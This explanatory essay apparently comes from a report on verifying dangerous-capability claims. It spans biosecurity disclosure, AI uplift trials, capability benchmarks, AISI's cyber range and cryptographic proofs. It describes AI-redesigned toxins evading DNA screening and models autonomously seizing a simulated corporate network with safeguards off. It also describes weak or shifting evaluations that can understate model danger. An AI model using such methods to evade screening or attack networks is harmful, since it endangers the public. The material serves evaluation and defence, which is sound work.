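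These scientists had no experiment to publish or withhold. They published their whole argument, with a technical report of about 300 pages, so any immunologist or ecologist could check it for mistakes. They also said they would change their minds if they saw compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them had hoped to build a mirror cell themselves, so they were warning against their own research. That makes their warning more credible than one from a company that benefits when people think its product is powerful.

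More openness can't fix a weakness in their argument, which is that the most direct test would be to build the organism they want to prevent. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, scientists remain divided over a ban at this stage, and no government has passed a law against the research. But the warning did influence policy, and in July 2026 the US government stopped funding the creation of mirror organisms. Analysis alone was enough to justify this precaution because it required giving up fairly little. No industry depends on mirror bacteria, and the scientists did not object to work on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

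### Proteins that passed DNA screening

Scientists can order custom DNA from companies, many of which use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worked with Bruce Wittmann, also of Microsoft, and the biochemist David Baker to test whether AI could defeat this check. They used AI to redesign a toxin and sent the designs to four companies, where nearly all the designs passed (The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, 2025). At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council read their paper and told them they probably should not distribute it.

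They took the advice and recruited specialists in screening to help fix the software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results two years later as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). Thousands of redesigned proteins had passed the original software undetected. By the time the paper came out, the team had developed and deployed updates that closed much of the gap.

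The public got the main results and learned that a fix existed. The most sensitive data went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organization launched in 2024 that also provides free screening software. IBBIS grants access in tiers, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material. Applicants must say who they are and why they want the data.

This is a small version of the system the NSABB called for in 2012. It was easier to build because far fewer people needed the data. Health officials around the world had a claim to the flu results, whereas the screening data mainly concern specialists who build or test the software. An independent organization was also willing to run the system, and the scientists arranged it before publication instead of promising it afterwards.

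Most of the people who checked the withheld material before publication were members of the team, which included staff from companies that make or screen DNA. They were not independent of the study, but they had little reason to exaggerate a failure in their own products. Any disbelief caused by the secrecy also mattered little, because only a few software developers had to act, and they had seen the evidence.

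Outside experts were partly satisfied. One, quoted by the Science Media Centre, welcomed the early discovery but said that predicting which future synthetic proteins might be dangerous would be a significant challenge. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gave the updated software a harder test. Two of the four programs did well without further changes and the other two improved after upgrades, but the researchers still saw an urgent need for other kinds of screening.

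The 2025 study was done entirely on computers, so it showed that the designs could pass the check but did not test whether the proteins would still be toxic. The fix also protects only against orders that a company screens. In June 2026, scientists, former officials, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

### US policy in 2026

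The US government revised its 2012 policy several times, most recently in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that a stricter policy replace it within months, but Reason (2025) reported that by September the deadlines had passed without one. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set out the new rules on 20 July 2026.

The earlier policies relied partly on lists of pathogens. The new one covers any biological agent and classifies research by its risk. It defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work that is likely to make an agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society.

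| Type of research | Position under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, including the creation of mirror organisms | No federal funding |
| Research that might turn out to be of this kind | Federal funding only after an independent body has reviewed it |
| Purely computational work, such as designing a new agent with AI | Allowed, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern |
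| Making an agent that somebody designed on a computer | Same rules as other laboratory work |
| Privately funded research | Not banned, but institutions with federal life-science funding must report risky projects |

Institutions and scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body. The policy gives two deadlines for their detailed guidance, mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the November deadline and keeps flagged projects on hold until the guidance and the review body are in place. According to 虎嗅网, there are 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

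The policy leaves publication mostly to the journals. It suggests that editors could review manuscripts on potentially dangerous work more strictly than usual, and a government summary, ASPR's page of the same title (2026), says the policy is not intended to impede publication. The government has followed the board's advice to catch dangerous work early, but it has not built the system for sharing sensitive results that the board also wanted.

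Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, said that the ways agencies could apply this policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

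The policy matters for claims about AI because it treats design and construction differently. A federally funded group could repeat the protein-screening study because that work was purely computational. But a skeptic who demands that somebody make a more dangerous pathogen to prove that an AI design works is asking for an experiment that the US government refuses to fund. A company could pay for it, since federal rules generally do not cover private research, except for work with certain listed pathogens and toxins (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). For now, the White House plans only to have a group of agencies monitor the combination of AI and biology (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

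### The case for openness

Many scientists think secrecy slows defenders more than attackers. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, vaccine makers started work within days. Attackers gained little from the genome because the virus was already spreading.

Openness also helps correct false alarms. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes a 2013 case in which researchers reported a new form of a dangerous toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralize. With the journal's permission, they withheld its genetic sequence. This made the toxin harder for an attacker to obtain, but it also made it harder for other scientists to check the claim or work on a treatment. About two years later, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin did neutralize it. The secrecy probably delayed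 this correction and may have increased the overall risk.

The argument is weaker for the flu papers. The general finding was enough to warn governments that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and the board's first plan would have published it. Health officials may not have needed the details. The Congressional Research Service quotes Kawaoka himself as saying it was more important to watch for dangerous traits than for specific genetic changes.

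People who develop countermeasures need the details, but the rest of the public usually does not. Controlled access could provide most of the benefit of openness if someone can identify the right people and reach them quickly. That is difficult when they work in dozens of countries, and a useful idea may come from someone who would never think to apply. Without such a system, the case for full publication is much stronger, as the board found in March 2012.

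### How far the comparison holds for AI

Few biological dangers can be patched. The protein study could follow the rules of software disclosure because the flaw was in software. Someone who discovers a biological danger should therefore check whether an attacker would need a service that somebody controls, such as DNA synthesis. If so, the discoverer can tell the service's operators first and give them time to respond. An AI company that controls the only copies of a model is in a similar position, since it can restrict access while outsiders examine the evidence.

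Tests in biology are also slow. An AI lab may replace a model before a trial of it ends, so the lab has to decide on protections with incomplete evidence.

Laboratory workers learn a great deal by practice that they never write down. This tacit knowledge makes it harder to judge how much a document would help a reader. The Congressional Research Service points out that even with the published methods, someone trying to modify the flu virus would have needed further knowledge and skill, which suggests that a paper is less dangerous than it looks. The same applies when a model writes out a correct method, so an AI laboratory that withholds a transcript on the grounds that any beginner could follow it should have evidence that beginners can.

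AI may also change how much tacit knowledge matters, because a chatbot can try to suggest why an experiment failed, which a paper can't do. Trials on harmless tasks can measure how much this helps.

The flu papers are somewhat encouraging. Both groups showed that a virus carrying features of H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals, but Kawaoka used a less dangerous virus than Fouchier. The board approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously but split over Fouchier's.

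## Tests on harmless stand-ins

Kawaoka learned much about H5N1 from a less dangerous virus, and a claimant can sometimes use something that isn't dangerous at all. A stand-in test uses a harmless task or an isolated system that resembles the dangerous one. If beginners using an AI model can produce a harmless virus in a laboratory, they could probably manage some of the steps towards a harmful one. The tester can publish the result, and often most of the method, without giving anyone instructions for causing harm.

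The more closely a stand-in resembles the real danger, the more convincing and hazardous the test becomes. Carrying out every step of making a deadly virus on a mild relative, for example, would produce excellent evidence, but it would also be practice for making the deadly one. Testers should therefore give up some realism for safety and explain in their report what they gave up.

### Designing the test

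Suppose a laboratory thinks its model could help beginners make a dangerous virus. It should start by breaking the project into steps and identifying the ones most people fail at. We would learn little from testing an easy step, because beginners could manage it without AI. For each hard step, the laboratory then looks for a harmless task that needs the same skill.

Next, the laboratory has to show that the stand-in resembles the dangerous task. Expert opinion helps, but testing the stand-in on people whose skill is already known is better. If working virologists pass and chemistry students fail, the stand-in probably measures something that matters in virology. If both groups pass, it is too easy. The laboratory should also list the steps it left out, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention.

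The laboratory should set a threshold before it sees any results. In its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other criteria, the model can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a general goal. Anyone can compare a later result with that definition, though people may disagree about which targets are hardened. A minimum success rate, such as at least a quarter of attempts, would make the threshold more precise.

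A claim about uplift needs a comparison group of people who try the same tasks with ordinary tools. When the AI works alone, testers often compare it with an older model instead. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is good evidence of progress between models, but not of uplift.

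Finally, the laboratory should report every attempt, because the best run alone doesn't show how often the model succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in five has about a 7% chance of failing 12 times in a row, so a string of failures doesn't prove that an attacker who keeps trying would fail too.

### Benchmarks with private questions

The cheapest stand-in is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. Its makers can publish a few harmless examples, the marking rules, and the scores of models and human experts. Keeping the other questions private avoids spreading hazardous information and makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

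In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common benchmarks differ in how closely they resemble laboratory work:

| Benchmark | What the model does | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Works out why a virology experiment went wrong, often from images | Whether a beginner could use the answer |
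| Parts of LAB-Bench | Among other tasks, finds errors that the makers inserted into published protocols | Whether this matters when an attacker can look up the correct protocol |
| Parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | Answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge | Whether textbook knowledge leads to practical skill |

Epoch AI considered the virology test the most informative. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on it, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. A beginner with o3 can't necessarily do twice as much as a virologist, because the virologist can also handle the equipment, notice when a culture looks wrong and recognize bad advice.

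Epoch AI argued that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little danger, while a high score doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. By 2025, models had outscored the experts on most of these benchmarks, so the results could no longer offer much reassurance.

Other tests were harder to interpret because the companies published so little about them. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model. It set one threshold at five times the score of people who had only the internet. That score was 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether a score could exceed 100%. Anthropic had still disclosed more than its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear threshold for any individual test, and Epoch AI found no published biological risk results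 from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

None of these tests properly measured manual skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, which skeptics regard as the main obstacles. Epoch AI suspected that skeptics overrate manual skill as an obstacle, and noted that many people already have access to laboratories. It concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. Learning more would require testing beginners in a laboratory.

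### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. The companies' safety filters were switched off, so they could not have caused a poor result.

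Participants attempted five tasks modelled on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which equipment and materials they needed. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers kept the tasks separate, so nobody practised one continuous project. This made the trial safer, but it means the trial can't show whether a beginner could complete such a project.

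Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, completion of all three core tasks, before the work began. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
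| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

On the main measure, the AI group did worse by one person. The confidence interval is wide, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters, had no effect, or multiplied the rate by 2.6. But the data are evidence against a fivefold gain like the one Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine.

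Although the trial found no significant difference, it was too small to rule out a moderate gain from AI, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If AI had really doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, by the researchers' own calculation.

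There were also signs that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. Still, it draws on much more of the data than a comparison of the nine completions, and a modest benefit seems the best reading of the trial.

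Participants' experiences help explain the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. In the DNA task, models often recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice such a mistake. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used AI more were no better at growing cells, so encouraging participants to use it more might not have helped.

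The trial provides little direct evidence about newer models, since even GPT-5 became available only two weeks before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst risk from leading models, noting that newer biology tools make fewer errors with genetic sequences and that people are likely to get better at using AI. The internet-only results should stay useful for longer because they show how hard the tasks are for beginners, which would help someone plan a larger trial of current models.

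### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

In cybersecurity, the usual stand-in is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. AISI's earlier tests relied on short hacking puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and that they poorly represented defenders watching for an attack. In a range, a model has to plan, combine many steps and recover when something fails.

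AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run. AISI spent five months building the range with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model's only goal was to gain administrator control of the research systems, and that it received no hints about how to do so.

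| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a better guide to what a user could expect. AISI also reported that the two successful models did original research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before, and said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

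AISI had set up a router incorrectly, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended. The models had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began like an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately. The mistake probably doesn't explain the improvement between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and failed every time.

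The network was unrealistic in other ways too. It had automated security software but, as in April, no active defenders. AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but is easier to search.

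AISI did not measure uplift for human attackers. Some news reports contrasted the model's five hours with AISI's five months, but Thesis9 points out that the model was taking a test and AISI was writing it.

The public can read AISI's technical report but can't repeat the experiment. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and OpenAI offers a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security professionals. AISI also has good reason to keep the network private, since it plans to test other companies' models on it and a developer with a copy could practise. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not state in its abstract whether any details of the attacks were withheld. A sentence on this would help readers judge how much of the evidence they are seeing.

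### How these tests go wrong

#### The stand-in is too easy or too different

A score near the maximum suggests that a test has become too easy. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known software flaws. It scored 39% when OpenAI used a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months. The new flaws may have been harder, or the model may have read about the old ones in training. Either way, someone who saw only the 100% would overestimate how well the model handles new flaws.

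Evaluators can judge whether a test is too different from the real task by asking what an attacker would still have to do after passing it. The participants in the laboratory trial did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, so their success rates may overstate what beginners could do from scratch. But a real attacker might be more determined than a paid volunteer and spend longer than eight weeks. Epoch AI had warned that laboratory trials could produce estimates that are too high or too low for reasons like these.

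#### The testers did not try hard enough

Weak testing mainly undermines claims that a model is safe. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how limited access and short deadlines cause outside testers to miss dangerous capabilities. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

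A report should give the number of attempts, the computing budget, the tools the model could use and whether its safeguards were on. The budget can determine the result. In February 2026, AISI estimated models' hacking ability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI counted tokens the same way both times, the February limit would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through, and AISI would have recorded a failure.

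Readers should also check whether performance was still improving when the testers stopped. AISI describes its December result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve it further.

#### The results are out of date

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* shows how quickly a result can go out of date. AISI tracks the length of hacking task that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a year-old result understates the task length by a factor of nearly six.

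The date of the test matters more than the date of publication. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A finding that models can't do something may no longer hold after the next release, while a positive finding usually stays true, though defenders may fix the flaws involved.

#### The threshold moves

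A tester who doesn't like a result can change what counts as passing. This is hard to notice in a single report, so readers should compare the report with the testers' registered plan or the company's previous report. Vague words such as "significant" make such a change easy to hide.

Some changes are reasonable. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success because they had given participants too little material to reach the original amount. They disclosed the change, and they made it before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour either one. Replacing an easy test with a harder one is also reasonable if the company publishes both scores, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. Readers should be more suspicious if a company raises its threshold just after a model crosses it and does not explain why.

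### A checklist for readers

The comparison group and the test's resemblance to the real task usually matter most in judging a company's warning of danger. If the company says a model is safe, the first things to check are how hard the testers tried and how old the result is.

- Does the test support a claim about the model's output, about uplift or about serious harm?
- What would an attacker still have to do after passing it?
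- How did experts, beginners with ordinary tools and older models perform?
- Did the testers say in advance which result would change their decision?
- How many attempts did they make, and what happened in a typical one?
- What budget, tools and safeguards did the model have, and was it still improving when they stopped?
- If they found no significant difference, how large a difference could they have missed?
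- Which model did they test, and when?
- Which mistakes, changes of plan and withheld details do they disclose?

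## Proving a result while hiding the method

Success on a harmless stand-in task never fully shows that a system can do the dangerous one. If a computer can check the dangerous result directly, a claimant can sometimes prove the capability while keeping the method secret. Three tools from cryptography help with this: commitments, public challenges and zero-knowledge proofs.

### Commitments

A commitment works like a sealed envelope left in public view. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a document of any length into a short code. Anyone can compute the code from the document, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the code.

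Suppose a researcher has found a flaw in a program and wants to record the discovery without naming the program:

1. She writes a report, m, and picks a long random number, r.
2. She computes c = H(m, r), where H is the hash function, and publishes c somewhere that other people will keep copies.
3. After the developers fix the flaw, she publishes m and r. Anyone can compute H(m, r) and see whether it equals c.

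The commitment is "hiding" if nobody can learn the report from c, and "binding" if she cannot later produce a different report that gives the same c. The random number r matters when the report is easy to guess. If her report said only "The flaw is in Firefox" and she hashed it without r, an outsider could hash the same sentence with each popular program's name in place of "Firefox" and see which hash matched c. With r included, the outsider would have to guess r too.

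This proves only that she had the document when she published the code. The document may be wrong. She could also commit to hundreds of guesses, one for each program, and open only the one that came true. Readers should therefore ask for a complete list of a claimant's commitments, including unopened ones.

In April, Carlini and colleagues published commitments for unpatched flaws that Anthropic had found. These covered attacks on web browsers, flaws in cryptography software and a way past a smartphone's lock screen, among other things. They acknowledged that the files behind the codes "could be empty" for all a reader could tell. They described hashing the documents without adding a random number, but nobody is likely to guess a long technical report word for word.

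Anthropic has since built a public ledger of commitments, which listed 7,349 of them on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry starts as a code and a date. Anthropic adds a severity rating after telling the maintainer about the flaw, then names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. It marks withdrawn entries but keeps them on the list, so readers can see how many there are.

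The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the code. A skeptic who wants to know what Anthropic had on a given day should look for a copy of the page saved by someone else.

The evidence that the flaws are real comes from people who have read the reports. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them. But Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without this check.

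### Public challenges

A public challenge is a problem that is hard to solve but has an answer anyone can check. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes longer. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the difference is so great that RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on it. Cook explains in *New RSA number factored* that people use a published list of such numbers to gauge how secure RSA is.

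On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020. The next day, Gudipati (2026) posted the larger factor, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, in a public collection of prime numbers. Anyone can divide RSA-260 by this factor and confirm that there is no remainder.

The factors prove that somebody solved the problem, but they don't show how. A new attack would produce the same factors as old methods run on enough computers. A laboratory that claims to have found a new attack should therefore solve a problem that known methods could not solve with any plausible amount of computing.

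It also matters who sets the problem. A claimant who sets it can start from the answer, for example by multiplying two large primes and then claiming to have factored the product. An outside challenger who knows the answer is better, but might leak it or collude with the claimant, and the public could not tell a leaked answer from a real solution. RSA Laboratories said it generated the RSA numbers on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, but the public had to take its word for this.

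ECDLP LIVE's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* avoids the problem. Elliptic-curve encryption, another common type, uses a secret number to calculate a public point on a curve, and finding the number from the point is hard. The site posts ten new puzzles every midnight. It derives the points directly from public random data instead of starting with secret numbers, so nobody has ever known the answers. The easiest puzzle can be solved in a web browser, and the hardest use curves that protect real systems. Because the puzzles are new each day, a claimant who solves one quickly can't have spent years on it in secret.

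A laboratory that solved one of the hardest puzzles would convince almost everyone, but would also show attackers which curve was weak. Anthropic and OpenAI have declined to disclose such details about the weaknesses they announced in December.

Sometimes a challenge arises by accident. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now help secure much of the web. The National Security Agency had supplied the five random-looking numbers, or seeds, used to generate them. According to an account in Schneier (2023), *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee thought to have made the seeds, could not reconstruct them because he had forgotten the phrase he started from. Some people suspected the agency had chosen seeds that gave it a backdoor.

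In 2023, after Solinas had died, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty of $12,288 for the answer, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. A team at Anthropic using Claude solved the puzzle on 16 October 2026. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time, not from a phrase.

Anyone can run the generator and compare its output with seeds that have been in print since 2000. A match by luck is practically impossible. A searcher who tried every second of ten years in a thousand different generators would test about 300 billion combinations. Since each seed is 160 bits long, the chance that any of them would match a given seed by accident is less than 1 in 10^36.

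The team could publish its answer because the answer was harmless, as are the factors of an RSA number. Other answers, such as the design of an attack, are dangerous in themselves. A claimant who has one needs a way to prove that it works without showing it to anyone.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common example, Ana wants to convince her colour-blind friend Ben that two balls are different colours. One is red and the other is green, but they look identical to him.

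1. Ben shows Ana the balls, one in each hand.
2. He puts them behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them.
3. He shows them again, and Ana says whether he swapped them.

If the balls were the same colour, Ana would have to guess, and she would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than 1 in a million.

The example has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

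- **Completeness:** an honest person can prove a true statement. Ana can see the colours, so she always answers correctly.
- **Soundness:** a cheat will almost certainly fail to prove a false one. If the balls were the same colour, Ana would soon make a mistake.
- **Zero knowledge:** the checker learns only that the statement is true. Ben never finds out which ball is red. He already knows whether he swapped the balls, so Ana's answers tell him nothing except that she can see a difference.

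Ana must not know in advance when Ben will swap the balls, for the same reason that a claimant must not set its own challenge. A video of the game would therefore not convince a stranger, who would suspect that Ana and Ben had planned the swaps together. A claimant who wants to convince the public can use a hash function to choose the tests instead. The function's output is effectively random, and anyone can check that the tests came from the function.

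Modern software can produce such a proof for almost any computer program. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, gives the example of a program that adds two hidden numbers and publishes the total, 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The program could instead be a demanding test, and the hidden input could be an attack that has to pass it.

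### Google's hidden circuits

Google used this approach in March 2026 for a claim about quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum, and much of the web. The size needed depends partly on the circuit, which is the list of operations the computer would carry out.

On 30 March, a team led by Google Quantum AI announced two circuits that needed a much smaller machine than earlier designs. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), one circuit needed at most 1,200 logical qubits, which are the machine's error-corrected units of memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of its time. The other needed at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

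Each logical qubit requires many physical ones to correct errors. The team estimated that either circuit would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than an earlier estimate. A machine that had done part of the work in advance could find a Bitcoin user's secret key in about nine minutes. Nobody has such a machine, and Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that the record as of July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits.

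Google's researchers had always published their circuits. Craig Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he found the main improvement a year earlier and meant to publish it as usual, but others objected. They argued that if quantum computers arrived within a few years, some companies would not have replaced their encryption in time, and publishing the circuits might help attackers more than defenders.

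Publishing only the estimates would have caused a different problem, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence. Babbush and colleagues thought that an alarming figure without evidence could itself amount to an attack on them, so they published the figures with a zero-knowledge proof and withheld the circuits. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google also spoke to the US government and urged other research teams to follow its example.

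#### What the proof covered

The proof concerned a single step of the attack, called point addition, which accounts for most of the cost. An ordinary computer can simulate this step. Google wrote a program that did the following:

1. It read the secret circuit and published a hash of it as a commitment.
2. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random test inputs.
3. It ran the circuit on every input and checked the answers.
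4. It counted the qubits and gates and checked that they were within the stated limits.

Google then published a proof that the program had finished without finding an error. If the circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130.

A circuit that bad would pass all of 1,000 tests only about once in 23,000 tries. But the tests depend on the circuit, so a cheat could make small changes to a faulty circuit until one version passed, which would take about 23,000 versions. With 9,024 tests, no computer could try enough versions.

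The cost of the whole attack follows from the cost of one addition. The attack needs 28 additions, each with 3 × 2^16 extra gates for looking up values in a table, and 16 extra qubits. The number of gates is therefore

28 × (gates in one addition + 3 × 2^16)

| | Circuit with fewer qubits | Circuit with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| One addition, as proved | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million gates |
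| Whole attack, from the formula | 1,191 qubits, 81 million gates | 1,441 qubits, 64 million gates |
| Whole attack, as announced | 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |

All of these figures are upper limits. Some news reports, including Bischoff's, presented the figures for one addition as those for the whole attack, which makes the attack look about 30 times quicker than it is.

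Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof did not cover the other parts of the attack or show how small errors would build up over 28 additions. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits also assumed that engineers could keep error rates low in a machine far larger than any yet built. These assumptions are reasonable, and experts can debate them without seeing the circuits. But readers who heard that Google had "proved" it could break Bitcoin in nine minutes might not have realized that the proof covered only one step.

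#### The forged proof

In April, Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's. It passed Google's checks and reported a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Keegan Ryan and his colleagues had found mistakes in Google's testing program. One let a circuit use gates the program did not count, and another let it do things a real quantum computer can't. The forged circuit used almost 6 million gates.

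Google fixed the program, and Babbush and colleagues noted the repair in the revised paper they submitted on 15 April. The circuits had not changed, and Google's scientific claims were unaffected. But for about two weeks, a dishonest team could have used the same mistakes to "prove" a more believable figure, such as 1.5 million gates, and nobody could have told from the proof that the figure was false.

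The mistakes were in Google's testing program, not in the mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs shift the need for trust from scientific experts to programming languages, software and the people who write it. Google had probably switched off some routine safety checks because every extra step adds to the computation needed to produce a proof. Ryan could find the mistakes because Google had published the program. A claimant who plans to rely on such a proof should publish the program first and invite people to try to break it.

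#### The reproduction

The circuits stayed secret for 63 days. On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published his own circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). They use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer gates. He released the full design and the code.

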